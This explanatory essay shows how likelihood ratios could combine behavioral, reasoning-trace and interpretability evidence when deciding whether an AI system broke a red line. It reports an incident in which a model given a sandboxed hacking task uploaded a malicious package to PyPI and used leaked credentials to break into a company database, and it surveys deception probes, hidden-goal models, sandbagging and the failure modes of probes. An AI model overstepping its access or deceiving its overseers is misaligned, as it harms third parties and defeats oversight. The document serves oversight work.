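# Combining behavioral and interpretability evidence with likelihood ratios in AI compliance findings

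## How a likelihood ratio turns evidence into a finding

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one account of events over another. Forensic scientists use it to report the strength of a DNA match, and legal scholars have argued for decades over whether courts should use it to weigh whole cases. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists and governments have proposed red lines for AI, which are rules that forbid a stated behavior or use outright. A compliance finding is an official conclusion about whether a system has crossed a red line, and the adjudicator is the court, regulator or treaty body that reaches it.

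An incident that came to light in 2026 shows how evidence can conflict. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Those actions look like a break-in, but the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was inside a simulation. Tools that read its internal activity "weakly suggested" that in some cases its statements conflicted with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state reflected.

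### Outputs, traces and internal readings

Outputs are everything a system does that reaches the outside world, such as the messages it sends, the commands it runs and the files it uploads. Investigators recover them from logs, and often from the records of third parties such as a repository or a hacked company. Outputs are much better evidence of what happened than of why. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on AI misbehavior, recommends writing down two to five rival explanations for any suspicious pattern. Its examples include role-play, confusion and plain instruction-following, any of which could produce the same log.

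A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working out what to do. In the Claude incidents, the model alternated between reasoning and acting, so a reader can compare each command with the reasoning just before it. Models do not write down everything that affects their choices, and Anthropic calls the trace useful but imperfect. The company still trusts traces, and a model's answers to follow-up questions, more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, not because of a measured error rate.

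Internal readings come from activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes between taking in words and producing them. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from those numbers. A natural language autoencoder describes them in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that one copy of the model turns an activation into a description, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close rebuild. These descriptions can reveal things a model doesn't write. In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this. The descriptions can also contain false details. One reported a phrase about a white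 jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anyone can catch an invented quotation by checking the transcript, but an invented motive is much harder to catch, so Anthropic looks for corroboration before fully trusting a reading.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule joins evidence of any of these kinds to a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives its odds form:

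posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a breach before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Odds of 1 to 4 correspond to a probability of one in five. The likelihood ratio is

P(evidence | breach) ÷ P(evidence | no breach)

where the upright bar means "given". It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the breach occurred than if it did not. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by ten, whatever they were before; a ratio of 1 leaves them alone; a ratio of 1/10 divides them by ten. The form suits official inquiries because it splits the work. An expert who knows how a tool behaves can supply the ratio, while the adjudicator, who has the rest of the case, supplies the prior. (Choosing that prior is a hard problem of its own.)

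Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, called the logarithm of the ratio the "weight of evidence". In *Weight of Evidence*, he compares it to weights in the two pans of the scales of justice and states the rule that initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. Turing named the units. A ban corresponds to a likelihood ratio of ten, and a deciban, a tenth of a ban, to a ratio of about 5/4, which Good took to be roughly the smallest change in evidence that a person can perceive. More loosely, a "weight-of-evidence assessment" is any structured judgment over several lines of evidence, with or without numbers.

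Good's illustration is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six is twice as probable from the loaded die, so each six adds 3 decibans in favor of loading. Any other throw has a ratio of 4/5 and subtracts about 1 deciban. If the die is fair, the average ratio per throw is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5, which equals 1. Turing proved that, in general, the expected ratio in favor of a false hypothesis is 1. Good recommended using the theorem to check calculations, and that check would also work here. If a laboratory's tool gives ratios that average 5 over a large set of innocent transcripts, the ratios are wrong.

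### "Improbable if innocent" does not mean "probably guilty"

People new to likelihood ratios tend to confuse the bottom half of the ratio, which is the probability of the evidence given innocence, with the probability of innocence given the evidence. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, and statisticians call it the transposed conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an expert who testifies that blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and that 5% of unrelated people would match by chance. Suppose the prior probability that the blood is the defendant's was 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. The true source would certainly match, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. The posterior odds are 20 to 99, which makes the probability that the blood is his about 17%, rather than the 95% someone might get by subtracting 5% from 100%.

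Evidence can be very improbable if the accused is innocent and still prove nothing. In the encyclopedia's example from a child abuse case, the prosecution offers evidence that a child rocks back and forth and that only 3% of non-abused children do. If 3% of abused children also rock, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rocking has no bearing on whether the child was abused. Similarly, an odd sentence found in one in a thousand honest reasoning traces should be given no weight until someone has counted how often it appears in dishonest ones.

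The defense lawyer's fallacy is to treat evidence as worthless because the conclusion remains improbable. Suppose 500 people in a town of 10,000 would match by chance. A defense lawyer may argue that the match is worthless because the defendant has only a 1 in 500 chance of being the source. But the match raised that chance twentyfold, from 1 in 10,000, so it is strong evidence even though the defendant is still unlikely to be the source.

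### Stating the hypotheses first

Neither probability in the ratio can be estimated until someone has written down what counts as a breach and what the alternative is. For example, a rule might prohibit AI systems from gaining unauthorized access to a computer, with no mental element, meaning no condition about what the wrongdoer knew or intended. Under that rule, the security company's own records would come close to settling whether the Mythos 5 incident was a breach, and the model's talk of a simulation would barely change the odds.

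Now suppose the rule forbids knowing deception, and the charge is that the model called its surroundings a simulation while representing them internally as real. The upload is no longer in dispute, and it does less to separate the hypotheses because a sincerely mistaken model might also have made it. The trace is now the statement whose honesty is at issue. The case therefore rests mainly on the internal readings, along with any experiment that bears on what the model took to be true. Forensic scientists draw a related distinction between hypotheses about the source of a sample, about what somebody did, and about whether it was an offense. A DNA match bears directly only on the source, just as a server log can tie a session to an upload without showing what the model knew.

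A ban on knowing deception makes a case depend on the evidence that investigators are least sure how to read. *Position* recommends that researchers avoid the language of intent unless they have causal-mechanistic evidence, that is, evidence about the internal process that produces the behavior, and it does not count a probe's accuracy as such evidence. Anthropic also reports more uncertainty about interpretability results than about traces.

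Drafters can avoid some of the difficulty by defining violations by capability and effect. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from IDAIS, a series of international meetings of AI scientists, takes this approach. It says that no system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses, or consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. Neither rule requires proof of intent. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is less clear-cut. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, its "critical safety incidents" include unauthorized access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury, which depends only on what happened. They also include a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert"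 controls or monitoring. A court could read "to subvert" as a purpose or as a result, and that reading would largely determine how much internal evidence matters.

The alternative hypothesis needs as careful a definition as the charge. "No breach" usually covers several innocent explanations, so the denominator of the ratio is the average probability of the evidence under each one, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. Leaving one out distorts the result. Odds of 3 to 1 for "it knew" over "it was confused" imply a 75% probability that the model knew only if there are no other possibilities. If the model may also have been playing a role, those odds alone don't determine the probability of either explanation.

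### A worked example

Suppose a rule forbids knowingly attacking a real system, and a model has attacked one. The adjudicator starts with odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%, that the model knew the system was real. The figures here are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if it knew | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output: it disguised where its traffic came from | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | +10.0 |
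| Trace: it called the target a simulation | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1/3 | −4.8 |
| Internal reading: a description mentions a real company | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | +3.0 |
| Together | | | 6.7 | +8.2 |

The posterior odds are 6.7 ÷ 9, or about 0.74 to 1, a probability of 43%. In decibans, −9.5 plus 8.2 gives −1.3. The evidence favors knowledge by nearly seven to one, but it is still more likely that the model did not know. Multiplying the three ratios is valid only if the signals are independent of one another both when the model knew and when it did not.

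The trace's ratio is the most open to dispute. An analyst who thinks that a knowing model would write "simulation" just as often as a mistaken one would assign a ratio of 1 instead of 1/3, and the probability would rise to 69%. The two analysts agree about everything in the file but differ over how often a knowing model would write innocent-looking reasoning.

### From posterior odds to a decision

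The posterior odds support a finding if they meet the standard of proof. A required probability p corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so 0.5 means even odds and 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. With prior odds of 1 to 9, reaching 0.95 takes a combined likelihood ratio of 171, compared with 6.7 in the example.

But why 0.95? Decision theorists derive the threshold from the costs of error. Let W be the cost of a wrong finding and M the cost of a missed breach. If the probability of a breach is p, declaring one has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and declining to declare one has an expected cost of p × M. Declaring is the cheaper course when

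p ÷ (1 − p) > W ÷ M

To support a finding, the posterior odds of a breach must exceed the number of times worse a wrong finding is than a missed breach. If a wrong finding is nine times worse, the probability of a breach must exceed 0.9. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) gives this threshold as s ÷ (s + 1), where s is the number of times worse the wrong finding is. If s is 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. An adjudicator who insists on 0.95 is in effect treating a wrong finding as 19 times worse than a missed breach.

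Günther is writing about criminal trials and counts only two aims: giving wrongdoers what they deserve and sparing the innocent undeserved punishment. He deliberately leaves out deterrence and public protection, which is why his threshold never falls below one half. An AI regulator can hardly leave them out, since a missed breach may mean that a dangerous system keeps running. If missing a breach were four times as bad as wrongly finding one, the formula would put the threshold at 0.2, and the regulator would declare breaches that it thought probably had not happened. Günther rightly regards that result as a problem for rival accounts. A better answer is to separate the finding from the precaution. A 20% chance of a grave breach may justify suspending a system during the inquiry without justifying a public declaration that it broke the rule.

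Most legal scholars do not accept that a standard of proof is just a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nothing shows which prisoner did not take part. Any prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet few people would convict him on that alone. Repeated testing of AI systems could easily produce the same situation. If a model attacks in 99 of 100 identical runs, the probability that it attacks in the next run is above the 0.95 threshold before anyone reads that run's log. One response is to require that the evidence also be reasonably complete, meaning that it includes what a conscientious investigation would be expected to find. This seems a sensible addition to any threshold for AI findings, since logs, traces and activations are usually available if somebody has kept them.

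### Who could make such a finding

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can sue over violations and seek penalties of up to $1 million for each, and a court would then decide whether the developer had complied. The European Commission also has enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act.

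Auditors can also reach conclusions, but they lack a regulator's power to enforce them. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the Claude incidents with access to transcripts and staff. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on frontier development can be open to verification, reporting and independent audit. No treaty body exists yet to do this. In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, signed a call to explore an international institution that would set standards and enable verification. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, doubts that a single new institution is the right place to start. He would first build expertise in many places, because governments otherwise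 risk depending on the companies they regulate for the evidence they need.

None of these bodies appears to have published a finding of an AI breach expressed as a likelihood ratio. Anthropic summarized its assessment in a table colored from green to red, with the internal evidence on Mythos 5 in orange and the word "weakly" attached. An adjudicator cannot tell from the table whether to multiply the odds by 1.5 or by 5.

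## R v Adams: weighing a strong match against conflicting testimony

In 1995 the defense in an English rape trial offered the jury a number for each important piece of evidence, which Anthropic's table does not provide. The jury had to weigh one very strong item of scientific evidence against ordinary testimony that pointed the other way.

According to Doyle's *Bayes' Theorem* (2021), a stranger attacked a young woman in a town north of London in April 1991. The police had the attacker's DNA profile but no match until 1993, when they arrested Denis Adams over a different sexual offense. The prosecution put the match probability, the chance that a random unrelated person would have the same profile, at 1 in 200 million. The defense replied that 1 in 20 million, or even 1 in 2 million, might be more appropriate.

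Apart from the match, the only thing connecting Adams to the crime was that he lived locally. The victim had described a man of 20 to 25. Adams was 37, and according to the Open University's account of the case, she judged him to be 40 to 42. She did not pick him out of a line-up, and she testified that he did not resemble her attacker. His girlfriend said that he had spent the night with her, and *Fundamentals of statistical evidence* (Aitken and Taroni, 2008) reports that nobody challenged the alibi at trial.

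Adams's lawyers feared that the DNA figure would overwhelm the other evidence. They called the statistician Peter Donnelly to explain how to combine the match with that evidence using Bayes' rule. Donnelly later wrote about the experience in *Appealing statistics* (2007).

### The calculation

*Scales of justice*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus that draws on an interview with the statistician Philip Dawid, gives the clearest reconstruction. It starts with the roughly 150,000 men aged 18 to 60 who lived in the area, and rounds up to 200,000 to allow for an attacker from elsewhere. Before any evidence is considered, Adams is no more likely to be guilty than any of the others, so the prior odds of his guilt are about 1 to 200,000.

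Adams's profile would certainly match if he was the attacker, and would match with a probability of 1 in 2 million if he was not, using the figure most favorable to him. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 million, and the odds become 2,000,000 ÷ 200,000, or 10 to 1 in favor of guilt.

The other evidence has ratios below 1. Suppose a victim would fail to identify her real attacker 10% of the time and would fail to identify an innocent man 90% of the time. The ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1/9. Suppose also that the girlfriend would give this alibi with a probability of 25% if Adams was guilty and 50% if he was innocent. That ratio is 1/2. Then

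10 × 1/9 × 1/2 = 10/18, or about 0.56 to 1

which is a probability of 36%. Two weak items have turned a probable conviction into a probable acquittal. The order of multiplication makes no difference, but the two items must be independent of each other.

The result depends heavily on which match probability the jury accepts.

| Match probability | Odds after the DNA | Odds after the failed identification | Odds after the alibi | Probability of guilt |
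|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 million | 10 | 1.1 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 1 in 20 million | 100 | 11 | 5.6 | 85% |
| 1 in 200 million | 1,000 | 111 | 56 | 98% |

Neither Plus nor Aitken and Taroni give a figure for Adams's own denial. *Evaluating DNA evidence* (Balding, 2016) treats a defendant's testimony as one more item of evidence with its own ratio. The ratio for a bare denial should be only slightly below 1, because guilty defendants usually deny the charge too. If 90% of guilty defendants and all innocent ones would deny it, the ratio is 0.9, and the 36% in the top row falls to 33%.

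A more specific statement can matter much more, depending on what the speaker already knew. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) gives a worked example in which a murder defendant claims that the killer was Samoan, and a DNA test supports him. The probability of his guilt is 36% if he spoke without knowing the test result, but over 90% if he knew it, since a guilty man could have fitted his story to the result.

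Accounts differ on the numbers the first jury heard. Aitken and Taroni say the jury was instructed with the ratios of 1/9 and 1/2 and a match probability of 1 in 20 million, which would give an 85% probability of guilt. *Plus* describes the ratios as rough estimates and says the defense encouraged jurors to choose their own. Balding (1997), in *Probable cause?*, reports that the defense suggested final odds as low as 3 to 1, which no row of the table produces. The table therefore illustrates Donnelly's method but does not record his testimony.

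### Why the Court of Appeal rejected the method

The jury convicted Adams. The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in April 1996 because the trial judge had summed up the Bayesian evidence badly, and in particular had given too little guidance to jurors who did not want to use the formula. The court also attacked the method itself. Those remarks did not bind later courts because the prosecution had accepted the evidence and nobody had argued the point.

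*Regina v Adams*, a digest of the judgment, quotes Lord Justice Rose's reasons at length. He thought jurors should reach a verdict by applying their "individual common sense and knowledge of the world" to the evidence as a whole, and he found it artificial to put a percentage on one item in isolation. He added that two jurors might agree on an item's strength but give it different numbers, and that they could settle the difference only by averaging, which would represent neither juror's view.

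At the retrial the judge allowed the method again. The jurors received calculators and a form with spaces for their own probabilities, and they also convicted Adams. The Court of Appeal dismissed the second appeal in October 1997. It called reliance on such evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment" and ruled that, unless a case has special features, experts should not lead juries to put numbers on non-scientific evidence. McNally and Lynch (2003), in *Science, "common sense" and DNA evidence*, describe the ruling as restoring a boundary between scientific and common-sense evidence, which the court thought necessary to protect the jury's role.

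Rose's point about disagreement is a good one, but jurors don't have to average their numbers. They can use the calculation to see which of their disagreements affect the outcome. Suppose one juror thinks there was a 10% chance that the victim would fail to identify her real attacker, and another thinks 50%. At a match probability of 1 in 2 million, they arrive at probabilities of guilt of 36% and 74%. At 1 in 200 million, they arrive at 98% and 99.6%, so their disagreement hardly matters.

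The court also came closer to Bayes' rule than its language suggests. In July 1996 it gave guidance on DNA evidence in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, which concerned a different man named Adams. It recommended telling jurors roughly how many other people would match and then asking them to decide, from the other evidence, whether the defendant was the guilty one. Balding's course notes give the formula behind that head count. If there are N other possible culprits and each has a probability p of matching, the probability that the defendant is guilty is

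1 ÷ (1 + N × p)

With 200,000 other men and a match probability of 1 in 2 million, this comes to 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91%, the same as Donnelly's odds of 10 to 1. In effect, the court accepted the first multiplication and left jurors to weigh the identification and the alibi by common sense. That may be reasonable for twelve people chosen at random, but a regulator with technical staff and months to write its decision has less reason to avoid the rest of the calculation.

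### Tribe and the presumption of innocence

The theoretical argument over using Bayes' theorem at trial is older than the Adams case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Finkelstein and Fairley (1970) wrote one of the first systematic analyses of trial evidence using the theorem. The constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe answered them in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), which remains the classic case against numerical proof.

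Tribe worried that hard numbers would lead jurors to neglect evidence that is difficult to quantify. Jurors who hear "1 in 200 million" may give too little weight to a hesitant witness because nobody can attach a comparable number to her testimony. Donnelly tried to solve this problem by putting numbers on the victim's and the girlfriend's evidence as well. We don't know whether this worked. Two juries heard the explanation and both convicted, but they may have accepted the prosecution's match probability, in which case the formula also supported a guilty verdict.

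Tribe also objected that jurors who start with a probability of guilt are no longer presuming innocence. The Supreme Court of Connecticut took the same view in State v. Skipper, a case about paternity evidence. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) argues that if presuming innocence required a prior of zero, no evidence could raise it and every jury would have to acquit, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The Adams calculation translates the presumption better, by treating the defendant as no more suspect than anyone else who could have committed the crime.

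Tribe also objected to naming a threshold. A jury that convicts at a 95% probability of guilt openly accepts some risk of convicting an innocent person, and he thought a legal system should not announce this. Bayesians reply that any standard short of certainty carries the same risk, whether or not anyone states it. That reply seems stronger for a regulator than for a jury, since a regulator must usually publish its reasons and apply them consistently across companies.

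Some skeptics would limit the numbers to the scientific evidence. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) suggests that a jury's whole decision may be too complex for a single probability. Many Bayesians accept this limit. *Forensic Statistics and Justice* (2014) reports a strong professional consensus that forensic statisticians should give a likelihood ratio, but adds that this does not oblige the court to apply Bayes' rule to the rest of the case. *Probability and evidence* (Mortera and Dawid, 2008) supports keeping the prior out of expert testimony because the prior may reasonably vary from juror to juror.

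### The paradox of purely statistical evidence

The example of the prison yard, where 99 prisoners attacked a guard, has a well-known counterpart in civil law. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid. The probability that any given spectator sneaked in is therefore 50.1%. A civil claim needs only to be more likely true than not, so the organizer could apparently sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who had paid.

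The legal scholar David Kaye replied in 1979 that the organizer's failure to produce anything more specific is evidence against the claim. An organizer with a good claim would often have a ticket stub or a witness, so the lack of either should lower the probability below one half. This argument doesn't work when everyone knows that no better evidence could exist.

Bayesians can also point out that the head count supplies only the prior odds, since it would be the same whether or not this spectator paid. A DNA match is statistical too, but it comes from testing the defendant, and the result would probably have been different if he were innocent. An adjudicator could require some evidence of this kind and still use the arithmetic. But Bayes' rule doesn't require it, so critics are right that people expect more of proof than posterior odds alone.

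### Comparing whole explanations

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think probability is the wrong model of what fact-finders do. They argue in *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics* (2019) that fact-finders compare the explanations the parties offer. In a civil case, the party with the better explanation wins. In a criminal case, the jury should convict if there is a plausible explanation of guilt and no plausible explanation of innocence.

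One of their arguments concerns claims with several elements. Suppose a plaintiff must prove both that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, and the two are independent, each with a probability of 0.6. Each is more likely than not, but the probability of both is only 0.36. Comparing whole stories avoids choosing between the two results. A Bayesian would answer that the plaintiff should lose because the claim as a whole is probably false, and that a rule letting him win needs another justification.

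In the Adams case, both sides had a coherent story. Either the victim misjudged her attacker's appearance and Adams's girlfriend was lying or mistaken, or both women were right and another man had the same DNA profile. It is hard to see how anyone could choose between these stories without estimating how many other men would match.

Explanations are still needed to decide which numbers to use. Aitken and Taroni discuss a murder in Hamilton, New Zealand, in which a witness saw a man of Maori appearance running from the scene and the police later arrested a Maori man. If the defense says that he was the runner but not the killer, nothing is known about the killer's ethnicity, and the match probability should come from the whole population. If the defense says that he was not the runner, the killer was probably still Maori, and the probability should come from Maori profiles. The same blood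 sample can therefore have a different likelihood ratio under each explanation.

Adams had a half-brother in his twenties whose DNA nobody tested. The figure of 1 in 200 million was for unrelated people, and relatives are much more likely to match. Balding gives an invented example with 100 unrelated suspects, each with a match probability of 1 in a million, and one untested brother, with a match probability of 1 in 100. Including the brother raises the probability of innocence from 0.01% to about 1%.

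### What a strong signal needs

The calculations so far also assume that the laboratory made no mistakes. An innocent person's profile can appear to match by coincidence, or because someone mislabeled or contaminated a sample. Balding's rule is that the probabilities of these two routes add together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that error would produce a false match between Adams and the crime sample once in 10,000 such comparisons. The probability of a reported match if he is innocent is then

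1/200,000,000 + 1/10,000

which is almost exactly 1/10,000. The likelihood ratio drops from 200 million to about 10,000. With the same prior, identification and alibi, the probability of guilt drops from 98% to 0.3%. Improving the match probability to 1 in a billion would make no noticeable difference.

A laboratory's overall error rate would overstate the risk of a false match here, because it includes errors that could not have produced this particular match. A randomly swapped label would be unlikely to give Adams the profile of an unknown man from a case two years earlier, whereas contamination between the two samples might. The prosecution needed an estimate of the risk of errors that could have produced this match, as well as the match probability.

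The same arithmetic applies when an internal reading suggests that an AI system broke a rule and the other evidence suggests that it did not. If the other evidence had ratios of 1/9, 1/2 and 0.9, like those for the victim, the alibi and the denial, its combined ratio would be 1/20. An internal reading with a ratio of 1,000 would outweigh it and leave a combined ratio of 50 in favor of a breach. A probe would have a ratio of 1,000 if it flagged every transcript that contained a breach and only one in 1,000 of those that did not.

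But suppose staff sometimes load the wrong transcript or the wrong version of the model, and these mistakes produce false flags in another 1% of innocent cases. The false-alarm rate then rises to 11 in 1,000, the probe's ratio falls to about 91, and the combined ratio falls below 5. Testing the probe on clean data would not detect these mistakes. An outside examiner would have to mix transcripts known to be innocent into the ordinary workload, without telling the staff, and count how many were flagged.

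## Deception probes: from an error rate to a likelihood ratio

The probe in the Adams comparison had an invented false-alarm rate. Researchers have measured real ones, mostly for probes meant to detect lying, and the results depend heavily on which innocent cases they chose. Much of this work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception.

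### How a linear probe works

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe Apollo's training method. Researchers take simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and present each one to the model as if it were the model's own reply. They do this twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. For each token of the reply (a word or part of a word), they record the activations at one layer of the model. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best separate the two sets of activations. If a token's activations are x₁, x₂ and so on, its score is

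w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and the score for a whole reply is the average over its tokens. The probe is "linear" because the score is a weighted sum. In training, the researchers leave out the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe sees "The blue whale is the" but not whether the sentence ends truthfully. The weights therefore have to capture the effect of the instruction.

Someone must then choose a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A common method is to score many honest replies and set the threshold at the level that only 1% of them exceed. This sets the false-alarm rate at 1%, but only for replies similar to the ones scored.

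Apollo trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and tested them on scenarios unlike the training facts. In one, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an inside tip and must then tell its boss whether it had one. In another, the model deliberately does badly on safety tests. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probes achieved an AUROC above 0.96 on such tests. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

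A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high likelihood ratio. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and used a probe to look for misleading reports. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, and 56.8% when it allowed 2%.

The 18.9% hit rate is per run and the 1% false-alarm rate is per turn, so it would also be wrong to divide one by the other and report a ratio of 19. The runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently across turns, about 15% of innocent 16-turn runs would contain at least one, and the ratio would be about 1.3. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would make the ratio higher, but finding out how much higher would require counting the innocent runs with at least one false alarm.

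### Choosing the innocent cases

When the units match, the likelihood ratio for a flag is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and flags 1% of ordinary honest chat. The ratio is 95, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into a 91% probability of deception. If the same probe flags 15% of honest replies that involve role-play or discuss deception, the ratio is about 6 and the probability is 41%. The ratio for a clean result barely changes, from 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or about 1/20, in the first case to 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or 1/17, in the second. A poor choice of honest replies for comparison therefore distorts the ratio for a flag much more than the ratio for a clean result.

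The false-alarm rate may be higher than 15%. *Position* reports stress tests of two of Apollo's probes on replies that were false or about deceit but not meant to fool anyone. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the replies when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's line. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of the replies and the other flagged 4%.

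Newer probes can do much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 163,016 transcripts of many kinds. One test used two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Researchers had trained the goal into one model, and the other was telling the truth. The test was demanding because, with the reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts could separate the lies from the honest denials. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials, a likelihood ratio of 31.

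| Innocent cases | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio for a flag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95% | 1% | 95 | Illustration |
| Role-play and talk about deception | 95% | 15% | 6.3 | Illustration |
| Honest denials of a hidden goal | 94% | 3% | 31 | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
| Medieval peasant, better probe | 100% at most | 4% | 25 at most | *Position* |
| Sarcasm, wrong-answer games, recital | 100% at most | 87–100% | 1.15 at most | *Position* |

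Researchers disagree on which cases are innocent. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted the characters' false statements as lies, reasoning that users see the same misinformation whatever the reason for it. *Position* counts the peasant's false statements as honest. Flagging the same sentence could therefore be a hit in one study and a false alarm in the other, so an adjudicator who uses a published error rate has to check that the study's labels match the rule being applied. *Position*'s labels are closer to a rule that bans knowing deception.

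Many of the eight probes failed, and von Klinski and colleagues traced some of the failures to features that only correlate with honesty. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer, 11, in square ones. A probe that had learned to treat obedience as honesty would rate the wrong answer as more truthful. Every earlier probe failed at least one of three such tests.

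In an investigation, as in the Hamilton murder, the defense should determine which innocent cases are used to measure the false-alarm rate. If a developer says its model was role-playing, the rate should come from role-play. Even an unlikely innocent explanation can lower the likelihood ratio substantially. Suppose an innocent model would have been role-playing in only one case in 20, and the probe flags 90% of role-play and 1% of other innocent cases. The overall false-alarm rate is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 5.5%, and the ratio falls from 95 to 17.

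### Choosing the kind of lie

The hit rate depends just as much on the kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues took a probe trained with Apollo's method and tested it on ten datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.984, when the model was plainly instructed to lie, down to 0.374, when the model was pressured to contradict a fact it had learned.

A figure below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score honest replies higher than lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a more extreme case. They extended Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies by open models, and trained probes mainly on direct fabrications. A simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 on lies about whether the model was human or an AI, but only 0.13 when the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. *Liars' Bench* had reported a similar 0.12 for a different model. A high score in that setting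 is evidence of honesty, so an investigator who multiplied the odds by 95 would move them in the wrong direction.

The activations did contain the relevant information, since a probe trained on half of the false denials and tested on the other half reached about 0.95. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organizations should match the probe to the kind of deception that worries them. They raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797 by choosing the best of 16 specialized probes for each dataset after seeing the results, but only to 0.721 with a single probe chosen beforehand. An investigator can't use the first method fairly, because reporting the highest of 16 scores for a suspect transcript would also raise the false-alarm rate. The investigator should instead choose a probe based on the charge before running any on the transcript.

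### From scores to ratios

Reporting only whether a score crossed the threshold loses information. The ratio of 95 is an average over all flagged replies, from those barely above the threshold to the most extreme. To find the ratio for a particular score, an analyst compares how common that score is among deceptive replies with how common it is among honest ones.

Suppose the scores for honest and deceptive replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the probe flags 95% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones. A score at the threshold or just under it then has a likelihood ratio of about 4, which is weak evidence of deception, while the average deceptive reply has a ratio of about 2,700. If investigators reported only whether the probe flagged a reply, a score at the threshold would receive a ratio of 95 and a score just under it would receive 1/20.

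The 2,700 should not be taken at face value because it depends on the tails of the curves, where there are few honest replies to check it against. A mislabeled transcript could also produce a high score, just as a contaminated sample could produce a false DNA match.

Calibration replaces the assumed curves with data. Logistic calibration, also called Platt scaling, uses cases whose true answers are known to fit two numbers, a and b, in

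ln(odds of deception) = a × score + b

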